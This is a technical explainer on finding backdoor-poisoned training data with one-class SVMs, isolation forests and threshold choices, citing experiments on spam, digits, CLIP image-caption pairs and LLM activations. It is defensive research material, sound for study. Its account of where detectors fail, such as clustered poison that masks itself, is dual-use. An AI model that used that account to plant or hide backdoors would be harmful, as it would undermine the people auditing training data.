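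For images, sound or text, the check on raw data is still quick enough to run, but finding nothing is almost no evidence that the data is clean. A defender with enough compute for two training runs should go on to check activations. The analysis between the runs is usually a small part of the work, though Tamang had to change software routines because the first one ran out of memory on matrices of about 5,000 by 8,192. Repairing the network can take less training than starting over. When Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training on those alone, the network converged in 14 passes through the data, compared with 80 from scratch.

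The main advantage of activations in terms of trust is that the defender doesn't need a reference set known to be clean. The defender must still assume that the poison is a minority of its class and that the network learned the trigger strongly. The network used for the inspection probably contains the backdoor, so nobody should deploy it. Computing the activations with a pretrained network avoids the first training run, but the defender then has to trust the network's supplier. A pretrained network also hasn't been trained on the trigger, so training won't have amplified the trigger in its activations.

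A defender can test the choice of features before relying on it. They can add a harmless mark to a few hundred samples in a copy of the data, change those samples' labels, train a network on the copy, and fit the labelled SVM to see whether it separates the marked samples from the rest. If it doesn't, the features are unlikely to reveal a real trigger of that kind. Successful separation shows that the features can reveal that mark, but it is weaker evidence that they would reveal a trigger with a smaller effect on them.

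## Fitting a one-class SVM

A defender who has chosen the features but has no labelled poison can fit a one-class SVM. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, describe it as a natural extension of the SVM to unlabelled data. The method separates the data from the origin with a plane placed as far from the origin as possible.

### The optimisation problem

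Fitting the detector means solving this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w · Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training sample i.

- n is the number of training samples, and xᵢ is the list of features of sample i.
- Φ (phi) converts the features into the coordinates in which the method draws its plane. Without a kernel, Φ(x) is just x.
- w is a list of weights, one per coordinate. Multiplying the weights by the sample's coordinates and adding up gives w · Φ(xᵢ), the sample's score. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.
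- ρ (rho) is the score that a sample needs to count as normal.
- ξᵢ (xi) is the slack, the amount by which sample i falls short of ρ. It is zero for a sample that reaches ρ.
- ν (nu) is a number between 0 and 1 that the defender chooses. The smaller it is, the more each unit of slack costs.

The plane lies at a distance of ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, so the first and last terms favour a distant plane. The middle term favours a closer one, because a more distant plane leaves more samples on the origin's side. After fitting, the outlier score of any sample x is ρ − w · Φ(x), which is positive outside the boundary and negative inside.

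Suppose a defender trusts three speed-limit images, with redness and yellowness of (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2), uses no kernel, and sets ν low enough to keep all three inside. The solution is w = (0.1, 0.1) and ρ = 0.02. A stickered stop sign at (0.6, 0.4) has w·x = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, so its outlier score, ρ − w·x, is −0.08 and the detector accepts it. A white speed-limit sign at (0, 0) has an outlier score of 0.02, so the detector rejects it.

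This result is backwards, and it isn't specific to these numbers. Without a kernel, w is a weighted average of the training samples. If every feature is zero or positive, as with pixel brightness or word counts, then so is every entry of w, and a trigger that only brightens pixels or adds words can never raise a sample's outlier score. Subtracting the average from each feature makes matters worse, because the fit picks the shortest weighted average available, which is then w = 0, and every sample gets the same score.

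### The kernel and its width

The usual remedy is the Gaussian kernel, which measures how similar two samples are:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²))

The kernel k(x, x′) equals 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It replaces the product Φ(x) · Φ(x′), so the software doesn't have to compute Φ. A sample's score becomes Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), a weighted average of its similarity to the training samples. The weights αᵢ are zero or positive and add up to 1. In a technical report on the same method, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues note that the sum may depend on only a small subset of the training data. The samples in this subset are called support vectors, and all others have a weight of zero.

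With a kernel of width σ = 0.1, the same three speed-limit images give ρ = 0.67. The stickered stop sign is so far from all three that its score is practically zero, so its outlier score is 0.67, the highest possible. The white sign gets 0.54, which is still a false alarm, because three images show very little of how ordinary signs vary.

The width σ determines how close two samples must be to count as similar. At a distance of σ the similarity is 0.61, at 2σ it is 0.14 and at 3σ about 0.01. If the kernel is too narrow, the accepted region shrinks to a small patch around each training sample, and the detector rejects most new clean data. Any tight group of poisoned training samples also gets its own accepted patch. If the kernel is very wide, the boundary approaches a single sphere around all the data and encloses any empty space between groups of clean samples, where poison could lie.

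A kernel width that works for a few features is too small for many. Two clean samples with 1,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, typically have a squared distance of about 2,000. With σ = 1, their similarity is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. A common default widens the kernel as the number of features grows, which raises the similarity to about 0.135. But a trigger that sets five of one sample's measurements to 3, as in the earlier example, lowers the similarity only to about 0.130, so the trigger is still hard to detect from total distance.

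Features also need comparable scales. If one feature is redness, from 0 to 1, and another is the picture's width in pixels, two signs can differ by 100 in width but by at most 1 in redness. Their squared distance is then between 10,000 and 10,001, so redness has almost no effect. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation solves this. A defender with a clean reference set should compute the standard deviations on that set and use the same values to scale the suspect data.

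A feature that never varies in the reference set needs separate treatment. Its standard deviation is zero, and some software leaves such features unscaled, so a bright pixel in an always-dark corner adds only 1 to a squared distance that may be in the hundreds. A rule that flags any departure from the constant value would catch the pixel.

### The smallest sphere

Another way to describe normal data is to find the smallest sphere that holds most of it. The sphere has a centre c and a radius R, and the fit minimises R² plus the same penalty on whatever falls outside. With the Gaussian kernel, this gives the same detector as the plane. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is

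‖Φ(x) − c‖² = k(x, x) − 2c · Φ(x) + ‖c‖².

The first term is always 1, because every sample is identical to itself, and the last term is the same for every sample. Only c · Φ(x) varies, so a sample is close to the centre when c · Φ(x) is high enough, which is the plane's condition too.

Without a kernel, the first term is the sample's own squared length, and the two methods differ. The sphere rejects samples that are far out in any direction, while the plane rejects only those on the origin's side. The sphere is therefore usually the better choice for a defender who wants a detector without a kernel.

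### What nu controls

Platt and colleagues wanted a region such that a new sample from the same source would fall outside it with probability at most ν. On the training data the limit is exact, and at most νn of the n samples can lie outside. If m samples lie outside, lowering ρ by a tiny amount δ raises the last term of the objective by δ, but it also shrinks each of the m slacks by δ, which reduces the objective by mδ/(νn). If m were greater than νn, the reduction would exceed the increase, so the fit would keep lowering ρ.

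When a one-class SVM is fitted to the suspect data itself, ν limits how much poison it can detect. If 200 of 10,000 untrusted samples are poisoned and ν = 0.01, at most 100 samples can lie outside the boundary. The detector therefore accepts at least 100 poisoned samples, and its detection rate can't exceed 50%. Raising ν to 0.05 allows up to 500 samples outside the boundary, but if 500 do fall outside, at least 300 of them are clean. The poisoned samples can also shift the boundary during fitting.

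Raising ρ instead of lowering it shows that at least νn training samples lie on or outside the boundary. With plenty of varied data, nearly all of these lie outside. A detector fitted to 10,000 clean samples at ν = 0.01 therefore flags about 100 of them, so flagged samples alone are not evidence of an attack.

When the defender fits the detector to a clean reference set, ν limits only the fraction of that set that falls outside the boundary, so the detector can flag all 200 poisoned samples or more of the suspect data. The reference set must be large enough for small values of ν to make a difference. With 30 trusted samples, every ν below 1/30 gives the same boundary, because less than one whole sample may lie outside. New clean samples will often fall outside that boundary, however small the defender sets ν.

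### One detector per class

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested one-class SVMs as filters for poisoned training data. The attacks aimed to raise the classifier's error on all inputs, not to plant a backdoor. The attacker chose poisoned samples to do as much damage as possible, regardless of how unusual they looked.

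The defence assumes that someone can check a small part of the data by hand:

1. Split the trusted samples by class.
2. Fit one outlier detector to each class.
3. Score the trusted samples and set each class's threshold at a chosen percentile of their scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of the trusted samples exceed it.
4. Score each untrusted sample with the detector for the class on its label, and remove it if it exceeds the threshold. Train on the rest.

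Step 4 uses the detector that matches each example's label, so an email labelled as spam has to resemble trusted spam to pass. The percentile replaces ν in setting the cutoff, which no longer has to be at an outlier score of zero.

Paudice and colleagues ran this on two tasks. One was Spambase, a collection of emails that they reduced to 54 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain term appears. They used 200 emails to train the classifier and another 200 trusted ones to fit the detectors. The other was telling handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, with 800 images for each purpose. On Spambase, 20% poison meant adding 40 attack emails to the 200 genuine ones. Averaged over ten random splits, with thresholds at the 99th percentile, the classifier's error rates were:

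| | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| One-class SVM | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Distance to nearest of 20 sampled points | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.041 | 0.079 |

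The third row shows a crude detector that draws 20 trusted samples at random and measures the distance from the suspect sample to the nearest of them. The last row shows the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a sample with the density around its neighbours.

On Spambase, the SVM undid about 70% of the damage, while the crude detector undid about 95%. With the fifth-nearest neighbour or the local outlier factor, the error was the same at every poison rate from 0% to 20%, which suggests that these two detectors removed every attack email. The SVM's error rose with the poison rate, so it was missing some attack emails. On MNIST, the SVM came much closer to the best detectors, and the gap between 0.078 and 0.070 is smaller than the variation between splits.

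The SVMs used no kernel, which may explain the poor result on Spambase. All 54 features are 0 or 1, so an attacker could add any number of unusual terms to an email without raising its outlier score. This can't be the whole explanation, because pixel brightness is never negative either and the SVM did well on MNIST. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel might have matched the neighbour-based detectors on both tasks, but the experiment didn't include one.

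The choice of percentile made little difference to the SVM. On Spambase at 20% poison, its error was 0.137, 0.136 and 0.137 with thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The local outlier factor was more sensitive to the threshold on MNIST, where its error was 0.155 at the 90th percentile and 0.079 at the 99th. High percentiles are unreliable in small sets. About 80 of the 200 trusted emails would be spam, so the 99th percentile for spam depends on the one or two most extreme among them.

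These error rates probably overstate how well the detectors would defend against backdoors. A few attack emails left in the training data barely change a spam filter's overall error, but a similar number of poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Flipped labels

Paudice and colleagues also tested label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels of genuine samples. Against this attack they used only the crude nearest-neighbour detector, with its threshold at the 99th percentile. With random flips on Spambase at 20% poison, the detector reduced the error from 0.180 to 0.149. This removed a little under half of the error added by the attack, whereas the same detector had removed nearly all of the added error in the other attack.

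Samples with flipped labels are harder to find because they are real emails. On average, they lie closer to the genuine samples of their new class than purpose-built attack points do. When the attacker flipped labels based on how they affected the classifier's error, the detector still worked on MNIST but helped little on Spambase. Almost any detector would flag a 1 labelled as a 7, but a polite commercial email could plausibly belong to either class.

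A method designed for training with wrong labels did no better overall. It helped somewhat against random flips on MNIST, but on Spambase it led to higher error than using no defence.

Label flipping resembles a backdoor attack more than the main experiment does. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" is a flipped sample with a small mark added, so a per-class detector can catch it without responding to the sticker. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples are correctly labelled, so the detector can't rely on a wrong label to catch them.

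### Tests on backdoors and activations

Few studies directly test one-class SVMs on backdoors, and there appears to be no published result from 2025 or 2026 for one fitted to a training set to find backdoor samples. In the nearest test, the SVM screens the inputs of a trained network. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender has at most 30 clean images and can see the network's output but not its internals.

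The method relies on the observation that a trigger overrides everything else in a picture. It cuts out a region of the input, pastes it into the same place in each of 30 clean images and records the labels that the network gives. If the region contains a working trigger, all 30 images get the attacker's label. If it contains only background, and the images come from ten equally common classes, about three match the input's label by chance. A second set of measurements comes from pasting the centre of each clean image over the input. A trigger in the corner stays visible, so the network still gives the attacker's label even though the original object is gone. A third set, meant for triggers spread thinly over the whole picture, comes from adding random noise to the input and counting how often its label stays the same.

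Fu and colleagues compute five metrics from these runs, each for 16 region sizes or noise levels. They fit a one-class detector to the clean images' values for each metric, and a sixth detector combines the five results. They use the local outlier factor by default but also tried one-class SVMs in its place. The features suit an SVM well because each of the first five detectors receives 16 numbers between 0 and 1 instead of thousands of pixels, and those numbers reflect the trigger's effect on the network, regardless of its appearance.

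A defender could apply the same measurements to training samples after training a network on them, but this would take a lot of computation. With 30 clean images, each sample requires about 1,440 runs of the network, or 72 million for a training set of 50,000.

Recent work on training data has favoured other detectors. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) compares ways to find poisoned data for CLIP, a type of network that learns from images paired with captions. It tests isolation forests and several detectors based on nearest neighbours, but not a one-class SVM. The neighbour-based detectors examine each sample's 16 nearest neighbours within a batch of 1,024. As a group they remained effective at poison rates as high as 10%, but at that rate the one based on local intrinsic dimensionality (roughly, how many directions the data spread out in around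 a sample) ranked every poisoned sample as more normal than every clean one.

A batch with 10% poison contains about 102 poisoned samples, so all 16 neighbours of a poisoned sample can be poisoned too. Using more neighbours restored the detectors' accuracy. A one-class SVM fitted to untrusted data could fail similarly if its kernel is too narrow, and a wider kernel might help for the same reason.

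More recent evidence on activations comes from a different problem. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to recognise unsafe inputs to language models using only safe examples. Its baselines include a one-class SVM on scaled activations. The paper's own methods first convert the activations, around 4,096 numbers in some models, into 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are active for any given input. The simpler method groups the safe examples into clusters and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest cluster centre, counting only the features that are most often active.

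They measured success as the probability that a random unsafe input scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simpler method scored between 0.762 and 0.937 on six language models. One of their two methods was the best unsupervised detector on four of the models. On the other two models, the better of their methods scored within 0.025 of the best unsupervised detector. A plain linear classifier trained with labelled unsafe examples scored at least 0.972 on every model.

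None of these experiments involved a backdoor, but the gap between labelled and unlabelled detection is relevant to a defender with suspect training data. When Chen, Kur and colleagues calibrated their methods with unsafe examples amounting to 1% of the data, performance became nearly optimal. If the same holds for poison, a defender who finds a few poisoned samples by hand should use them to calibrate the detector, not just delete them.

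## Fitting an isolation forest

An isolation forest also works without labelled poison, but it has no kernel to choose and measures no distances between samples. It scores a sample by how few random splits separate it from the rest. It is quick to fit and easy to understand, but it has trouble with backdoors because poisoned samples come in groups.

### Trees without labels

An ordinary decision tree chooses the splits that leave each side least mixed. As Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, point out, the usual measures of mixing, Gini impurity and information gain, depend on the class labels. An isolation tree has no labels to go by, so it splits at random:

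1. Draw a random subsample of the data, usually 256 samples.
2. Pick a feature at random.
3. Pick a threshold at random between that feature's lowest and highest values, and divide the samples at the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each part until every sample is alone, the remaining samples are identical, or the tree reaches its depth limit.
5. Build the other trees in the same way, each from a new subsample.

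The depth limit is the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up, which is 8 for 256 samples.

The documentation for *IsolationForest* in the Python library scikit-learn has an example with one feature and four samples, at −1.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 100. The first threshold can fall anywhere between −1.1 and 100, and 98% of the time it falls between 0.5 and 100, which isolates the sample at 100 in one split. The next threshold then falls between −1.1 and 0.5, and seven times in eight it separates −1.1 from the other two. The tree has now reached its depth limit, which is 2 for four samples, so 0.3 and 0.5 stay together.

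Each threshold lies between a feature's minimum and maximum, so multiplying a feature by 100 does not change the scores, and the defender can skip the scaling that a one-class SVM needs. Fitting also takes little compute, because a hundred trees use at most 25,600 different samples, however large the dataset is. The forest then scores every sample, including those that no tree used.

### The score

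The path length h(x) is the number of splits that sample x passes through in one tree. The forest averages it over all the trees and converts the average, E(h(x)), into a score:

s(x) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n))

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here n is the subsample size and H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is roughly ln(i) + 0.577. The formula for c(n) gives the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree with n entries. An isolation tree has the same structure, so c(n) serves as the typical path length.

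For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.118 and c(256) is about 10.24. Higher scores are more suspicious. A sample with a mean path length of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.24), or about 0.71, and one with a mean path length of 10.24 scores 0.5.

If k samples remain together in a leaf, the forest adds c(k), an estimate of how many more splits would separate them, to their path length. In the four-sample example, c(2) is 1, so 0.3 and 0.5 each get a path length of 3. With 256 samples and a depth limit of 8, this correction keeps every score above about 0.29, although scikit-learn's documentation describes normal samples as scoring close to 0.

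### A group of near-copies

Suppose a backdoor's poisoned samples are so alike that splits can't tell them apart, and that three splits cut the whole group off from the clean data. The number of poisoned samples in the subsample then determines the score:

| | 1% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples among 256 | about 3 | about 26 |
| Splits that cut off the group | 3 | 3 |
| Addition for the group, c(k) | 1.67 | 5.71 |
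| Path length | 4.67 | 8.71 |
| Score | 0.73 | 0.55 |

This is an illustration, not an experimental result, and the three splits are an assumption. A single poisoned sample cut off by three splits would score 0.82. (The code of scikit-learn uses the logarithm to estimate H even for small groups, which changes the two scores to 0.75 and 0.56.)

A score of 0.55 is not unusual for clean data. MathWorks' *Anomaly Detection with Isolation Forest*, the documentation for MATLAB's version, scores 150 iris flowers, and 16 of them average more than 0.55.

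This happens even when the poisoned samples aren't exact copies. Once a node contains only the poisoned group, the tree picks thresholds within that group's range, so it separates samples that differ by 0.001 as easily as samples that differ by 1. A group of 26 still needs several more splits, however close together its samples are.

Fitting a separate forest to each class can make the problem worse, because a poison rate of 1% overall can mean 10% within the poisoned class. But a stickered stop sign looks much stranger among speed-limit signs than in the whole dataset, which has many genuine stop signs, so the forest might isolate the poisoned group in fewer splits. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

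Pelletier (2024) proves in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that isolation forests are effective at detecting geometrically isolated points. A poisoned sample surrounded by near-copies isn't geometrically isolated.

### Masking, swamping and very rare poison

This problem is an instance of *masking*, in which anomalies are so numerous that they conceal one another. *Swamping* means mistaking normal samples for anomalies. It tends to happen when the two lie close together, because the forest then needs more splits to separate the anomalies, which makes their scores harder to tell from normal ones. Liu, Ting and Zhou, who introduced the isolation forest, blamed both problems largely on too much data and recommended small subsamples.

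A smaller subsample helps only a little in the illustration. At 10% poison, a subsample of 32 contains about 3 poisoned samples, and their path length drops from 8.71 to 4.67. But the typical path length also drops, from 10.24 to about 6.12, so the score rises only from 0.55 to 0.59. The benefit may be larger on real data, because a smaller subsample also contains fewer clean samples near the poison, so fewer splits may be needed to isolate the poison.

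Small subsamples can also miss very rare poison. At a poison rate of 0.2%, about 60% of subsamples of 256 contain no poisoned samples. If the trigger is a single bright corner pixel, the trees built from those subsamples can't split on it, so a poisoned image takes the same path it would have taken without the trigger. With subsamples of 1,024, this would affect only about 13% of the trees. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate could fit several forests with different subsample sizes and inspect the highest-scoring samples from each.

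### Fitting on clean data only

In a forest fitted to a clean reference set, no tree splits a feature outside the range of values in that set. If the four-sample example lacked the sample at 100, all the thresholds would lie between −1.1 and 0.5. A new sample at 90 would fall on the same side as the sample at 0.5 at every split, so both would get the same score. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel would give 90 the highest possible outlier score.

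MathWorks recommends fitting the forest to uncontaminated data to detect anomalies in new samples. This can work because a new sample with an extreme value gets the same short path as the most extreme clean sample. But values more extreme than that don't raise the score further, and a feature that never varies in the clean data has no effect on the score.

The defender can avoid this by fitting the forest to trusted and suspect data together. If each forest is fitted to 900 trusted samples and a batch of 100 suspect ones, a 10% poison rate in the suspect data becomes 1% in the mixture, which also reduces masking. Checking 50,000 suspect samples this way requires 500 forests, but each is quick to fit.

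### A few useful features among many

Irrelevant features can hide a small trigger from an isolation forest, although Cao and colleagues list robustness to such features among the advantages of isolation methods. If a trigger changes 5 of 1,000 features, a path of eight splits has only about a 4% chance of using any of the five, so about 96% of the trees contain no evidence of the trigger. If the defender keeps only 32 features, including those five, the chance rises to 74%.

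*High-Dimensional Outlier Detection*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the difficulty of finding outliers in data with many features. It shows four scatter plots of the same data, each using a different pair of features. Point A is an outlier in one plot, point B is an outlier in another, and the other two show no outliers. Irrelevant features similarly make outliers harder to detect.

Liu, Ting and Zhou's remedy is to select features by kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare extreme values. Normally distributed features have a kurtosis of 3. A pixel that is bright in 1% of images and dark in the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, so it would rank near the top. Kurtosis is less useful when poison is common. If poisoning makes the pixel bright in 10% of images, its kurtosis falls to about 8. Like scaling, selecting by kurtosis also favours rare but harmless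 values.

*PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, 2019) is designed to detect anomalies that a few feature values can identify. It scores each sample by the sparsest box that contains it, where a box sets lower and upper limits on some of the features. The box "corner pixel brighter than half" covers half of that pixel's range but contains only the poisoned images, so it is sparse even though those images resemble one another. Its density is a fiftieth of the average when 1% of the images are poisoned, and still only a fifth at 10%. This score looks better suited to simple triggers than counting random splits, although with hundreds of features many clean images will also lie in some sparse box.

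### Unusual combinations

A standard isolation tree tests one feature at a time, but it can detect some unusual combinations of values by testing several features in turn. Cortes's *An Introduction to Isolation Forests* gives an example with two groups of points, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and a single outlier at (−1, 1). Each of the outlier's values is common on its own, but a vertical split between the groups followed by a horizontal one isolates it.

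Other combinations of pixel values need many more splits. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, so plotting one against the other gives a narrow diagonal band. A trigger that makes one pixel bright and its neighbour dark would put a sample beside the band, even though each value is ordinary on its own. A forest limited to vertical and horizontal cuts has to approximate the band with small steps, while a single diagonal cut could separate the sample.

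These cuts also distort the scores. In Cortes's example, the forest gives low anomaly scores to empty areas that line up with the groups horizontally or vertically, because a cut through a group continues across the empty space beside it. Poison in one of these "ghost" regions would look more normal than it should.

*Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) proposes two solutions. One is to rotate the data at random before building each tree, so that the distortions average out. *Detecting Anomalies Using Rotated Isolation Forest* (Monemizadeh and Kiani, 2025) returns to this idea. The other solution, which Hariri and colleagues prefer, is to cut at random angles by choosing a random weight for each feature, adding up the weighted values and placing the threshold on the sum. They found no appreciable difference in computation time. Since the sum combines features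 with different units, scaling matters again.

According to *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026), cuts at random angles are particularly effective for high-dimensional data with complex dependencies between features. But a small trigger has almost no effect on these cuts. In the earlier example of five altered measurements among 1,000, every cut now includes the trigger, but the trigger shifts a typical random sum by only about 0.2 of that sum's standard deviation. The paper's own variant lets the user favour cuts in chosen directions, which makes the forest more sensitive to the corresponding features. This could help a defender who knows which columns an attacker can change.

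The 2010 extension SCiForest also combines features, but it chooses thresholds that leave the values on each side as uniform as possible. *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2010) reports that SCiForest separates clustered anomalies even when they lie very close to normal points, which makes it the most relevant variant for backdoors. In the earlier illustration, cutting off the group of 26 with one split instead of three would raise its score from 0.55 to about 0.64. The group's size would still make it harder to detect, since a group of 3 scores 0.73 even when cutting it off takes three splits.

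Another option is to keep the trees and change the score. In *Isolation forests: looking beyond tree depth* (2021), Cortes tried several scores on forests with angled cuts. When a median density score replaced path length, the chance that a random outlier outscores a random normal sample rose from 0.61 to 0.70 on the Spambase emails but fell from 0.956 to 0.944 on thyroid data. A density score may be worse at detecting backdoors, because tightly grouped poisoned samples are dense and so can look normal.

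Cao and colleagues also describe the deep isolation forest, which passes the data through neural networks with random weights and fits the trees to their outputs. This allows curved boundaries in the original data. But these networks, like a pretrained network, don't amplify the trigger.

### Trees, subsample and contamination

The usual settings have changed little since the original paper:

| Setting | Usual value | Effect of changing it |
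|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 100 | More trees make the scores steadier but take longer |
| Subsample size | 256, or all the data if there are fewer samples | Smaller subsamples reduce masking but more often miss rare poison |
| Features available to each tree | All | Fewer features concentrate the trigger's effect in fewer trees |
| Contamination | Depends on the software | A higher value flags more samples |

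MathWorks notes that average path lengths usually settle well before 100 trees, but 100 trees may not be enough to detect a small trigger among many features. If only 4% of trees split on the trigger, a forest of 100 has about four such trees, and their number will vary a lot from one fit to the next. A forest of 1,000 has about forty. The larger forest doesn't change the trigger's small average effect on the score, but it reduces the random variation that can hide that effect.

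The subsample size can change which samples the forest flags. MathWorks fitted one forest to the iris data with subsamples of 50 and another with subsamples of 100, and set each to flag seven flowers. Only five flowers were on both lists. Some of that difference may come from chance, so it's worth fitting the forest several times with different random seeds before deleting any samples.

Contamination is the share of the data that the defender expects to be anomalous. Unlike ν in a one-class SVM, it does not affect the fit. It changes only the cutoff, not the trees or the ranking of samples. By default, MATLAB treats every training sample as normal, while scikit-learn flags every sample that scores above 0.5. In the MathWorks example, 49 of the 150 flowers had average scores of at least 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 would flag about a third of an ordinary dataset.

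MATLAB and scikit-learn also report scores with opposite signs. A high score is suspicious in MATLAB, but scikit-learn negates the score, so the most suspicious samples have the lowest scores. A defender who removes the highest-scoring samples in scikit-learn would delete the most typical clean samples and keep the poisoned ones.

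## Setting the threshold and coping with untrusted data

A detector gives every sample a score, and the defender chooses the cutoff above which samples are flagged. The best cutoff depends on how rare the poison is and what the defender does with flagged samples, so the detection rate alone is a poor basis for choosing it.

### Good detection, low precision

In the 2017 test on printed fours, the decision trees flagged 99.8% of the triggered inputs and 12.2% of the clean ones. Suppose a detector with the same rates runs on 100,000 training samples, of which 1% are poisoned. It flags 998 of the 1,000 poisoned samples and 12,078 of the 99,000 clean ones, so its precision is 998 / 13,076, or about 7.6%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the same detector's precision drops to about 0.8%.

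With π for the poison rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to systems that detect computer break-ins and concluded that the false alarm rate limits them. In the example with 1% poison, raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the precision, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it. At 0.1% poison, even a detector that catches every poisoned sample reaches 50% precision only if it flags no more than about one clean sample in 1,000.

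The table compares the trees' rates with those of an imaginary stricter detector, which catches only half of the poison but flags just 0.1% of clean samples:

| Poison rate, of 100,000 samples | Trees' rates: poisoned and clean samples flagged | Precision | Stricter detector: poisoned and clean samples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,980 and 10,980 | 48% | 5,000 and 90 | 98% |
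| 1% | 998 and 12,078 | 7.6% | 500 and 99 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 100 and 12,188 | 0.8% | 50 and 100 | 33% |

The stricter detector is much better for a defender who plans to inspect each flagged sample. But at 1% poison it leaves 500 poisoned samples in the training set, which can be enough for a backdoor, while the trees leave two. A defender who deletes flagged samples without inspecting them might reasonably prefer the trees, even though this means losing an eighth of the clean data.

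The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but it can also fall when poison is rare. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) tested a backdoor detector at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, and its detection rate fell at 0.1% for four of the attacks.

### The removal budget

Many anomaly detectors, such as the isolation forest, set the threshold using the contamination, which is the expected share of anomalies. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022) point out in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that this separates the anomalies exactly if the ranking is perfect and the share is correct.

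If the defender deletes every sample the detector flags, the contamination parameter sets the fraction of the dataset that is removed, regardless of how much is poisoned. At 5%, the defender deletes 5,000 of 100,000 samples. If the set has no poison, all 5,000 are clean. If 20,000 samples are poisoned, at least 15,000 of them stay and make up at least 15.8% of the remaining data. In general, if the fraction removed, b, is below the poison rate π, the detection rate is at most b/π. If b is above π, the defender deletes clean samples amounting to at least b − π of the original dataset.

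*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed removal budget of 5% on image-caption pairs, 20% of which were poisoned. A model trained on the remaining pairs still had an attack success rate of 97.6%, compared with 99.2% when nothing was removed. The paper's own filter, which sets its budget based on the data, removed 20.07% of the pairs, including all the poisoned ones, and attack success fell to 4%.

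An adaptive budget can also delete a lot of clean data. The same filter removed 5% to 10% of the pairs in unpoisoned collections from a single source, and 20% in an unpoisoned mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from one source and under 6% from another, which changed the proportions of the sources.

Removing the right number of samples doesn't help if the ranking is bad. In a test with 50% poison, Li and colleagues gave a simpler cutoff rule the true poison rate. The rule removed half the data and caught 50.8% of the poison, about what random deletion would have achieved. Their own filter removed the same amount and caught 92.1%. A ranking can even be backwards. At 10% poison, deleting the top 10% of samples by one of the scores in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* would remove only clean samples and raise the poison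 rate to 11.1%.

In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, a short preliminary study, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) gave isolation forests, one-class SVMs and the local outlier factor wrong contamination ratios on six datasets. Accuracy mostly held up, except for all three detectors on credit-card fraud and the isolation forest on one set of network attacks.

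The SVMs and decision trees were tested on equal numbers of normal and anomalous samples, so their accuracy scores understate the problem of false alarms. Flagging another 5% of the normal samples lowers accuracy on such a test by only 2.5 percentage points, but it adds 4,950 false alarms in a training set of 100,000 samples with 1% poison.

### Choosing a budget when the poison rate is unknown

Perini and colleagues estimate the share of anomalies without labels. They score every sample with ten detectors, including an isolation forest and a one-class SVM, and group samples with similar sets of scores. They then estimate how likely the highest-scoring groups are to be anomalous. Over 22 datasets, the estimate was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, the smallest error among the 22 methods they compared.

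The estimate is useful when a tenth of the data is anomalous, but at 1% poison its typical error is larger than the poison rate. The default settings also assume only a 1% chance that the data contain no anomalies, which doesn't suit a defender who thinks the set is probably clean, though the user can change this. The method also assumes that anomalies get the highest scores, but a tight group of poisoned samples may get ordinary ones.

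*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) proposes cleaning the data at a series of assumed poison rates and comparing the training error each time. On a dataset about the drug warfarin with 4% poison, the error fell steeply until the assumed rate reached 4%, then levelled off. Beyond that point, cleaning removed legitimate data and the model's test performance got worse. This method works for poison that the model fits badly. A network with a backdoor usually fits its poisoned samples well, so the error may not level off in this way.

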